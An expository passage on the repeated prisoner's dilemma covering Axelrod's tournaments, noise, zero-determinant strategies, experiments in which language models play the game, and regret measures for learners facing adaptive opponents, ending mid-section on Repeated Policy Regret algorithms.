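The folk theorem permits nearly every outcome when players are patient, so it seems to be of little use in predicting which one will occur. In the prisoner's dilemma, patient players in equilibrium may cooperate always, never, or in a pattern that gives one of them nearly all the benefit. The economist Jean Tirole called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin themselves complained in 1993 that the theory "does not make sharp predictions". Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that two programs "reached an equilibrium" of this game conveys almost no information.

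The objection is only partly right, because the theory does make predictions when γ is low. Below the thresholds it rules out cooperation, and experienced subjects do largely stop cooperating there. Above the thresholds, the objection is correct as far as equilibrium theory goes, so we need to ask instead which of the many equilibria a given learning process reaches.

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data from experiments with people, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so. They were another 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted fifteen rounds rather than five. Subjects seem to revise their estimates of what others will do and of how long games last. If a group starts near the belief at which cooperation becomes worthwhile, a few early games may therefore be enough to lead it to cooperation or to defection,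 even though the payoffs and γ are the same for every group.

Garrido-Merchán lists three things besides the learning rule that help select the outcome when programs play: how much of the history they can use, the discount factor, and whether they share a source of randomness. A program without memory can only sustain mutual defection, so comparing it with one that remembers the last round is a poor test of which learns better. Likewise, a researcher who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may only have rediscovered the threshold of 1/2. The same question of selection arises when some strategies score higher than others in Robert Axelrod's tournaments, and when pricing algorithms settle on one of the many prices that the folk theorem allows.

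## Tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, from short programs to language models

The folk theorem allows patient players a huge range of outcomes but gives no way of choosing among them. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies in practice. He invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had the programs play one another to see which strategies earned the most points.

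### Axelrod's two tournaments

The first tournament attracted 14 entries. Each one played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each match lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance, and Axelrod ran the round robin five times to make the scores more reliable. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won with an average of about 504 points a match, or 2.52 a round. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

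Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 entries. A known last round gives programs a reason to defect near the end, so this time he announced that each match would end with probability 0.00346 after every round. This corresponds to γ = 0.99654, well above the thresholds for cooperation in the previous section, and gives an even chance that a match ends within 200 rounds. In practice, he drew five match lengths once and used the same five for every pair. His report lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308). In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) infer from the reported average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

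Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so its opponent can defect at most one more time than it does, and it finishes either level or 5 points behind. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses by 199 points to 204. But two copies of tit-for-tat get 600 points each, while two programs that always defect get 200 each. In a field split equally between the two strategies, tit-for-tat averages about 400 points a match and constant defection averages 202.

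Axelrod attributed the result to five properties of tit-for-tat: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation when the opponent does, it is not designed to outscore the opponent, and it is simple enough for others to understand. Knight and colleagues found support for the first three when they recompiled the surviving Fortran code and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.878 points a round and cooperated 92% of the time, and the other leading programs almost always cooperated with one another.

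The reruns also show that luck affected who won. Tit-for-tat won 63% of them, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of mutual or alternating defection, and it checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent seems random or hostile. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so with a different random seed Borufsen's program might well have won and become the most famous strategy in this literature.

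### A favourable field

A strategy's score depends on the strategies it plays against. People who entered the second tournament knew the results of the first, and according to Knight and colleagues, many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it. The average cooperation rate was 75%, and only the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Tit-for-tat does well against such opponents because it rarely has to retaliate.

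To test how much the result depended on which strategies entered, Knight and colleagues added others from a library of 209. With one extra entrant, tit-for-tat still came first in 85% of the possible tournaments, and with three extra entrants it did so in 61%. When they added all 209, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in sixteenth place, and tit-for-tat finished lower still. Seven of the top eight programs had been trained by automatic search instead of designed by hand. They cooperated with other strong programs and exploited weak ones, whereas tit-for-tat defects only when its opponent has just defected.

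The criticism is correct but easy to overstate. Tit-for-tat is hard to beat when most players reciprocate, but a more elaborate program can score higher in a varied field by telling its opponents apart.

### One mistaken move

Neither of Axelrod's tournaments included noise, a small probability that a player makes the opposite of the move it chose. The table shows what happens when player A defects by mistake in round 2, first when both players use tit-for-tat and then when both use win-stay lose-shift, a strategy explained below. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

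| Round | Tit-for-tat A | Tit-for-tat B | Win-stay lose-shift A | Win-stay lose-shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | D (mistake) | C |
| 3 | C | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | C | C | C |
| 5 | C | D | C | C |

The tit-for-tat players fall into the cycle of retaliation from the previous section because each copies the other's last move. This lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.5. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it may lead to mutual defection as easily as to mutual cooperation.

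With a steady error rate the damage is worse, and a formula in Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, makes it easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates after the opponent has cooperated, and q the probability after the opponent has defected. For two identical players, the long-run cooperation rate x satisfies x = q + (p−q)x, so

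x = q / (1 − p + q).

A tit-for-tat player who errs with probability ε has p = 1−ε and q = ε, which gives x = 1/2 whether ε is one in ten or one in a million. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, and each player averages 2.25, the same as two players tossing coins would.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two remedies in the early 1990s. One, generous tit-for-tat, always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with probability g. A patient opponent who defects once gains 2 points immediately and then loses 3 with probability 1−g, so a single defection brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1−g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3. An opponent who always defects gets 1 + 4g a round, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as g is below 1/2, so 1/3 is the tighter limit. At that value each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, and one mistake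 leads to two further defections on average before cooperation resumes. With an error rate of 1%, two such players cooperate 97% of the time.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. In the table, A gets 5 from the mistake and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. Unlike generous tit-for-tat, this strategy also exploits an opponent who always cooperates, because it keeps defecting after an accidental defection.

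Win-stay lose-shift does badly against constant defection. It alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5, while the defector gets 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. When γ is below 1, the defector does slightly better than mutual cooperators do, because the 5 comes first. With these payoffs, then, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium strategy only if players care solely about their long-run average.

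Nowak and Sigmund also let strategies spread through simulated populations in proportion to their success. In Wolfe and Plotkin's account, populations in which players reacted only to their co-player's last move usually ended in unconditional defection. Occasionally tit-for-tat became established, and generous tit-for-tat then replaced it and kept defectors out. When Lorens Imhof and Nowak later added mutation, generosity did not last, and the populations cycled indefinitely between cooperation and defection. On this evidence, tit-for-tat matters mainly as a step toward more forgiving strategies.

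Noise also changes Axelrod's ranking. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% error rate, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. They point out that this is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have built in some forgiveness if the rules had mentioned errors.

### Zero-determinant strategies

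In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. For three decades, most people working on this game had assumed that neither player could control the other's score.

In a game between players X and Y, X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), with X's move written first. If Y also looks back only one round, the probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the last one, so play is a Markov chain with four states. For example, the chance of moving from CD to CC is p(CD) times Y's probability of cooperating after defecting against a cooperator. Except in some special cases, the outcomes settle into fixed long-run frequencies v(CC), v(CD),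 v(DC) and v(DD), which do not depend on the opening moves.

Now count how often X cooperates. This is v(CC) + v(CD), and it must also equal the average of X's four probabilities, weighted by how often each applies. Setting the two equal gives

v(CC)·[p(CC) − 1] + v(CD)·[p(CD) − 1] + v(DC)·p(DC) + v(DD)·p(DD) = 0.

X chooses everything in this equation except the frequencies. The average payoffs are weighted sums of the same frequencies: s(X) = 3v(CC) + 5v(DC) + v(DD) and s(Y) = 3v(CC) + 5v(CD) + v(DD). X can therefore choose the four probabilities so that the equation relates s(X) to s(Y). Press and Dyson derived this from a determinant that equals zero under X's choice, so these rules are called zero-determinant strategies. Y cannot avoid the relation by using a longer memory, because the equation follows from X's rule alone.

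Suppose X wants to exceed the 1 point from mutual defection by three times as much as Y does, so that s(X) − 1 = 3·[s(Y) − 1]. For each outcome, X subtracts 1 from both players' payoffs, then subtracts three times Y's result from their own. X multiplies the difference by a scale factor, here 1/26, so that it fits within the range of a probability.

| Last round (X, Y) | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | First minus 3 × second | Probability that X cooperates |
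|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. X then averages 41/11, or 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or 1.91. X's surplus over 1 is 2.73 and Y's is 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If Y cooperates at random half the time, the averages are 2.56 and 1.52, and the surpluses are again in a ratio of three to one. Y can raise their own payoff only by cooperating more, and X gains three points for each point Y gains, which Press and Dyson called extortion.

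X can instead fix Y's score. If X uses the probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, in the same order as in the table, Y averages exactly 2 however Y plays. Neither method guarantees X a good score.

Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze based their 2013 evolutionary reply on that limitation. When two of these extortioners meet, each enforces a surplus three times the other's, so both surpluses must be zero and the two end up defecting forever. The same happens against tit-for-tat, whose long-run average payoff always equals its opponent's, so both surpluses must again be zero. In a population of tit-for-tat players who get 3 from one another, a lone extortioner gets 1 and soon dies out.

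Extortion can still spread among unconditional cooperators. If a share e of the population are extortioners and the rest always cooperate, an extortioner averages 3.73(1−e) + e and a cooperator averages 3(1−e) + 1.91e. Extortioners score higher when they are rare, but they meet each other more often as they spread, and their advantage is gone once they reach 4/9 of the population.

An opponent who refuses to yield also lowers the extortioner's payoff. If Y switches from constant cooperation to constant defection, Y's payoff falls by 0.91 a round and X's falls by 2.73, three times as much. Extortion works against an opponent who adjusts passively towards higher payoffs, but X has more to lose than Y if Y understands the situation and can hold out.

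The same algebra yields generous strategies. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin proposed one in which X's score falls short of 3 by twice as much as Y's. It cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4, so two copies of it cooperate fully. When Knight and colleagues added the entrants from Stewart and Plotkin's own tournament to Axelrod's second one, this strategy came first with 2.834 points a round, ahead of tit-for-tat, which came fourth with 2.812. Other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

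### Language models as entrants

A language model can play without a program written for the game. Before each round, the experimenters send it a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and a transcript of the match so far, and read its move from the reply. The transcript is its only memory of the match. The model's parameters stay fixed during play, so in the terms used earlier it is a strategy, not a learning rule. It may adapt to an opponent during a match, but only as tit-for-tat does, by responding to a record that grows each round.

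In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play 144 different games with two players and two actions each. Every game lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this in the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the cooperator 0. GPT-4 opened with cooperation, but after a single defection by its opponent it never cooperated again, even if the opponent cooperated in every remaining round. With such an opponent, mutual cooperation occurred in at most 10% of rounds under nearly all variations of the prompt. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

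Akata and colleagues describe this as unforgiving. It is also the best reply to that opponent, because defecting against a player who always cooperates earns 10 points a round instead of 8. When they told GPT-4 exactly what the opponent would do, it defected in every round. But when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection, as generous tit-for-tat does to cope with noise.

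In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models competed with classic strategies such as grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The first six tournaments had 24 players each. The seventh had 20 and left out all the classic strategies except a random player and one that inferred its opponent's type. After each of five phases, the more successful strategies gained copies at the expense of the others. After each round, a match ended with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, which the prompt stated, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The table gives the share of moves on which each model cooperated.

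| Model | 10% chance of ending (γ = 0.9) | 25% (γ = 0.75) | 75% (γ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not run |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not run |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

At γ = 0.25 steady cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had disappeared from the population by the third phase. By the end, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other 8 used a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Gemini scored only slightly more points per round than GPT-4o mini (2.21 against 2.17), but the reproduction rule was designed to magnify such differences. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so the population counts are less reliable than the cooperation rates.

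The models had to explain each move, and two other language models coded a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. In the 75% tournament, Gemini's explanations mentioned the chance of the game ending far more often than GPT-4o mini's did, though only ten of GPT-4o mini's were available for comparison. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drives the decisions. The correlation is consistent with that conclusion, but they did not test whether a model's moves change when it reasons differently or not at all.

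### Reading a strategy out of a model

A model's match results depend on its opponents' behaviour as well as its own strategy. To isolate the strategy, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, with the actions labelled L and R. The answers give the five probabilities that define a memory-one strategy, which can then be analysed like any other.

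All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, and all but Gemini 2.5 Pro always cooperated in the first round. They differed in how they reacted to defection.

- GPT-4o's answers amounted to grim trigger.
- Claude Sonnet 4 defected after being exploited and cooperated in every other case, a strategy known as Forgiver.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to win-stay lose-shift, but cooperated after only 21 of 50 mutual defections.
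- GPT-5 fell between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver. After exploiting its opponent it cooperated 27 times in 50.
- Llama 3.3 70B played a form of generous tit-for-tat and forgave 13 of 50 defections.

In an infinitely long game without discounting, all five strategies are Nash equilibria. At γ = 0.99, only those of GPT-4o and Llama still are. The payoffs against win-stay lose-shift explain why Forgiver fails so easily. A constant defector alternately gets 5 and 1 against win-stay lose-shift, which beats steady cooperation once future payoffs are discounted even slightly.

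Pal and colleagues then added a line to the prompt giving the chance that the game would end, which they varied from 1% to 50%. Claude used Forgiver throughout. Llama switched to grim trigger and used it at every value. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium even at 50%, where γ equals the threshold of 1/2. Gemini and GPT-5 sensibly cooperated less as the horizon shortened, but neither reached an equilibrium strategy. Whether a model responds to γ therefore doesn't show whether it is playing an equilibrium.

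In a separate experiment, the models played each other for ten rounds. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but in no other round, and the other four models never defected. Against a cooperator, cooperating in a known last round earns 2 points less than defecting, whatever a player believes about the opponent's reasoning. Doubt about whether the opponent would use backward induction therefore cannot explain why the four models cooperated in the last round.

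### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 25 models and 38 games. One game is a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, ten announced rounds and randomly chosen labels for the two actions. Models played one another and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, at 71.5%, and GPT-5 Nano least, at 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at 56% and GPT-5.4 at 48%.

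The models diverged even more in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% up to round 9, and then fell to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 57% of last rounds, compared with the 10 to 20% that Affonso cites as typical for people. Affonso suggests that these Claude models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but concedes that they may just not apply backward induction here. Some of the fall from nearly 100% to 57% may also be retaliation, since the opponents included programs that always defect.

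Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation rate better than its size or generation does. But rates also vary widely among models from the same developer. Within OpenAI's range, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, the full GPT-5 cooperated in nine rounds out of ten. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time immediately after being exploited in Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in 50 trials. The prompts also differed, so not all of these differences can be attributed to the models.

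Findings of this kind also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited results about language models on newer models, and 44% of the effects had largely vanished. The finding that GPT-4 did not forgive is best read as historical, and the models in the 2026 results already have successors.

Repetition itself seems to affect how recent models play. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played once, whether or not they reason at length before answering. Pal and colleagues, by contrast, observed near-universal cooperation in the first round when the prompt mentioned several rounds.

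Some researchers have the model write a complete strategy, which they turn into code before play begins. One reason, according to *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), is that models choosing move by move had failed to notice simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their own moves. Users can also inspect a written strategy in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the 2025 study as finding that cooperative strategies came to dominate under most prompts when the starting population was balanced. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, however, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that when agents put their own gain first, strategies from more recent models tend to leave the group worse off than those from older models.

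### Reciting a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about games, and that literature is in the models' training data, so a model might reproduce what it has read instead of working out what to do. A model that simply repeated the most famous answer would play tit-for-tat. None of the five models in Pal and colleagues' main experiment did so, and each gave a different answer, although developers train such models on much the same literature. This counts against the idea that models just repeat the most famous answer, but they may still be reproducing other strategies they have read about, because win-stay lose-shift, grim trigger and Forgiver are all in the literature too.

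Researchers usually rename the actions to keep a model from recognising the game. Akata and colleagues called them F and J, tried other letters, reversed their order, gave the payoffs in dollars or coins, and used different cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. However, this test is weaker than it looks, because a model can still recognise the game from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which identify it about as clearly as its name does.

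Changing the payoffs is a better test of whether a model responds to them. Pal and colleagues set mutual cooperation at 10, cooperating with a defector at 0, defecting on a cooperator at 10 + x and mutual defection at x. They then raised x from 0 to 10, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. As x rose, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection, and GPT-4o and Gemini moved from win-stay lose-shift to versions of grim trigger. Llama became less likely to cooperate after mutual defection, though not steadily. Claude played Forgiver at every value of x below 10. Four of the five models therefore responded to the payoffs, while Claude's answers look much more like a fixed strategy.

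They also described the last two rounds instead of one, which produces 21 situations and is a case that researchers have studied far less. The strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still cooperative equilibria, while those of Gemini and Llama were not equilibria. If the models could only repeat known results, all of them would probably have done badly in this test.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers useless. That is true of a memorised sequence of moves, but a model could still apply a memorised principle. Textbooks commonly advise defecting when the future is short, and a model that has absorbed this advice could cut its cooperation to 2%, as Gemini did, without any fresh analysis. Few would say, however, that a person who applied the same advice after a course in game theory was merely reciting.

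Wording can matter more than any of these parameters. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports that GPT-4 sometimes cooperated in a one-shot dilemma between friends on the grounds that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. The lack of later rounds is usually an argument for defection. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 kept to Forgiver whether the game was likely to last two rounds or a hundred, but it switched to almost constant defection when they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points".

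## Learning against an opponent that remembers

Like the entrants in Axelrod's tournaments, a program that learns during a single repeated game does not know in advance which strategy it will face. Suppose its opponent may be playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. All three are fixed rules, so a learner that could restart the game after each attempt would soon find the best reply to any of them. In a single game it can't restart, and every move made to gather information becomes part of the history that the opponent reacts to.

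### An irreversible test

A learner can test its opponent by defecting in round 1, cooperating in rounds 2 and 3, and then settling on whichever action scores higher. Three rounds are enough to identify the opponent. Tit-for-tat cooperates, defects and cooperates again. Grim trigger cooperates once and then defects twice, and a constant defector defects all three times. Against tit-for-tat, the test lowers the learner's score by only 1 point. The learner identifies grim trigger just as quickly, but by then the opponent will defect forever, so the learner can get at most 1 point per round.

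The table gives the learner's total over 100 rounds for this plan and three others. The last column adds an opponent who always cooperates.

| Learner's plan | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 100 | 500 |
| Cooperate first, then copy | 300 | 300 | 99 | 300 |
| Test, then settle | 299 | 102 | 98 | 496 |

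If only the first three opponents are possible, the learner does not need the test. It can cooperate first and then copy the opponent, which loses 1 point against constant defection and nothing against the other two, apart from the 2 points that defecting in a known last round would add.

The fourth opponent rules out this option, because grim trigger and unconditional cooperation look the same until the learner defects. Let p be the probability that the learner ever defects against an opponent who has cooperated so far. The learner's long-run average payoff is then at most 3 − 2p against grim trigger, where 3 was possible, and at most 3 + 2p against the unconditional cooperator, where 5 was possible. The two shortfalls, 2p and 2(1−p), add up to 2, so every learning rule falls short by at least 1 against at least one of these opponents.

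The same thing can happen when the partner isn't trying to exploit the learner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe a game in which the learner has two actions and faces one of two partners, without knowing which. One partner lets the learner get 2 per round as long as it has only ever played the first action, and the other does the same for the second action. After a single wrong move, either partner switches permanently to a safe action that gives the learner 1 per round. The opening move therefore determines whether the learner can keep getting 2, and the best it can do is choose that move by tossing a coin, for an expected 1.5 per round.

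### Regret against recorded moves

Researchers often judge a learner by its external regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the actions the opponent actually took. A learner is "no-regret" if its external regret per round tends to zero whatever the opponent does. Multiplicative weights, a standard example, keeps a running score of what each action would have earned and gives actions with higher scores exponentially more probability.

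If two players use tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, they cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. Constant defection against the other player's 100 cooperative moves would earn 500, so each player has an external regret of 200. But tit-for-tat would have answered constant defection by defecting from the second round on, so constant defection would have earned only 104. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret assumes the opponent reacts to the player's original moves while the player makes different ones, which is impossible.

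A player can also have low external regret while playing badly. One who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 104 and has an external regret of zero, because tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times, and defection is the best reply to each of those moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari call this a way of cheating, since a learner can reduce its regret by provoking the opponent into moves against which every alternative scores poorly.

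In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner must end up defecting in nearly every round. Each time it cooperates, defection would have earned at least 1 point more. Its external regret is therefore at least the number of rounds in which it cooperated, so regret per round can vanish only if the share of cooperation does too. Two such learners end up defecting against each other in nearly every round, earning about 1 point each per round. The independent Q-learners that Wunder, Littman and Babes studied can earn more, but their regret per round is not guaranteed to vanish.

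### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose a measure that counts the opponent's reactions. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the learner's payoff in round t as a function of all its actions so far. The policy regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ uₜ(a, a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ),

where both sums run from round 1 to round T, and a learner that randomises takes the expected value of the second. The comparison is with what a constant action would have earned if the learner had really played it from the start. After 100 rounds of mutual tit-for-tat, each player's policy regret is 0. For the player who always defects against tit-for-tat, it is 300 − 104 = 196.

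No learner can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that responds only to the learner's first action. A learner with k actions must open with at least one of them with probability 1/k or more. The opponent punishes the learner in every later round if it opens with that action, and rewards it otherwise. The learner's expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Its external regret is still zero, because nothing it does after the first round changes its loss.

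Much milder opponents cause trouble too. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*, show that players cannot achieve zero regret if even one of them is slightly responsive to the others' actions. In a working paper, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) had concluded that neither of two kinds of regret is satisfactory, because ordinary regret ignores opponents' reactions and can lead to unrealistic behaviour, while a version that includes those reactions need not vanish.

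Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain a positive result by assuming that the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m moves. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block's average payoff as the result of a single round. Against tit-for-tat, where m is 1, cooperating for a block of 20 rounds averages 3, or 2.85 just after a block of defection. Defecting averages 1.2 just after a block of cooperation and 1 otherwise. Cooperation is now clearly better, so an ordinary no-regret method given only these averages learns to cooperate. Using blocks slows learning. If a method's external regret grows like the square root of T, the policy regret of its block version grows like T to the power 2/3. Blocks don't help against grim trigger, which reacts to a defection however long ago it happened.

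Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret, and sometimes a learner cannot have both. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the learner chooses 0 or 1 in each round. After two 1s in a row, another 1 earns 1/2 and a 0 earns 1. Every other move earns nothing. Playing 1 forever earns 1/2 per round, which no other pattern beats, but external regret compares this with playing 0 in every round as if the learner's previous moves had still been 1s, which would earn 1 per round. Repeating the pattern 1, 1, 0 brings external regret down to zero but earns only 1/3 per round.

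Such payoffs need not arise between players pursuing their own interests. Arora and colleagues show that both players' policy regret also vanishes if they use no-regret methods, such as multiplicative weights, whose next move depends little on the last few rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners still end in mutual defection, and their policy regret is low only because neither reacts to recent moves strongly enough for the other to gain by cooperating.

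They also describe the outcomes that players without policy regret can reach, called "policy equilibria". These include every outcome that players without external regret can reach, along with others such as cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. That cooperation qualifies because a player who switched to constant defection would earn 1 per round instead of 3. Players with low policy regret can therefore cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so.

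### Partners who always forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem shows that forgiving opponents can defeat a learner too. It concerns partners whose behaviour is "open-ended", meaning that whatever has happened before, a learner that commits to one action from now on will get the same long-run average payoff as if it had played that action from the start. Grim trigger is not open-ended, but many natural learning rules are. One is fictitious play, which always plays the best reply to the frequencies of the other player's past actions. In a game where the two players share the same payoffs, it eventually plays the best reply to any action that the learner sticks to, but this can take a long time. After 1,000 rounds of one action, the learner may have to play another for more than 1,000 rounds before its partner switches.

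Loftin and Oliehoek study a game in which both players pick one of N actions and get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. They prove that for any learning rule there is an open-ended partner against whom the learner falls short of the best fixed action by about ½·((N−2)/N)² per round. With ten actions, the shortfall is about 0.32 per round, where a perfect score is 1.

- Some learners eventually settle on one action. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, and from then on matches only the action that the learner was least likely to choose. The learner usually gets 1/N per round from chance matches, when it could have had 1.
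- Other learners never stop exploring. A partner who knows the learning rule can predict roughly when the next switch will come. It plays at random until after that time and would start to match only if the learner stayed longer. Any action would earn 1 per round if the learner stuck to it, but the learner never stays long enough to find out.

A learner that may do either, for example by tossing a coin at the start, faces a partner who combines the two methods.

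This partner may be unrealistic. It has to know the learner's rule in detail, and against learners of the mixed kind its strategy may be impossible for any computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed against all computable partners of this type. The partner also spoils a game in which cooperating would be in its own interest. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest excluding such behaviour by requiring that a partner's way of adapting be a best reply to some plausible belief about the learner, and no more complicated than it needs to be.

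The theorem is a more serious problem for methods that were already in use. Several earlier algorithms have been proved to match the best fixed strategy, but the proofs assume that a learner can evaluate any strategy by trying it for a limited time. Even fictitious play, one of the simplest ways a partner can learn, violates this assumption.

### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, go a step further than policy regret. They hold the opponents' strategies fixed instead of their moves, and they let the comparison be with a whole strategy instead of a single action. Let J(π, σ) be a player's total expected payoff over T rounds when the player uses the strategies π = (π₁, …, π_T), one for each round, and the others use σ. The Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret, is

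max over π̂ in C of J(π̂, σ) − J(π, σ).

C is the set of strategies the learner is compared against. A strategy in C may respond to the history and may change from round to round. After 100 rounds of mutual tit-for-tat, the best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 302 points instead of 300. The RP-Regret is therefore 2 however long the game lasts, while external regret grows by 2 every round.

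#### Conditions on change and memory

With no limits on C or on the opponents, RP-Regret can grow in proportion to T whatever the learner does. Liu and colleagues prove this with a guessing game. An opponent always sets a coin to the side that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time. An alternative strategy that can change every round can guess right every time. C must therefore exclude strategies that change too fast. It must also exclude strategies with perfect memory, because a fixed strategy that can count the rounds could contain the whole list of correct guesses.

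The opponents need imperfect memories too, or they could punish an opening move forever. Limiting their memory to the last round is not enough, because a player can carry information forward by repeating its own last move. For example, a player can follow grim trigger by cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round, yet one defection has permanent effects.

Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of older events to fade. If two histories agree on their last L rounds, an action's probability after one may be at most 1/(1−ρ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, for some fixed ρ below 1. This restriction is strong because it applies even when the histories have nothing in common (L = 0), so no action's probability may vary by more than a factor of 1/(1−ρ). Tit-for-tat violates this limit for every ρ, since its probability of cooperating goes from 1 to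 0.

#### Three algorithms

The first method assumes a procedure that can solve difficult non-convex optimisation problems. It shows that the conditions on change and memory are sufficient, but it is not a practical algorithm.

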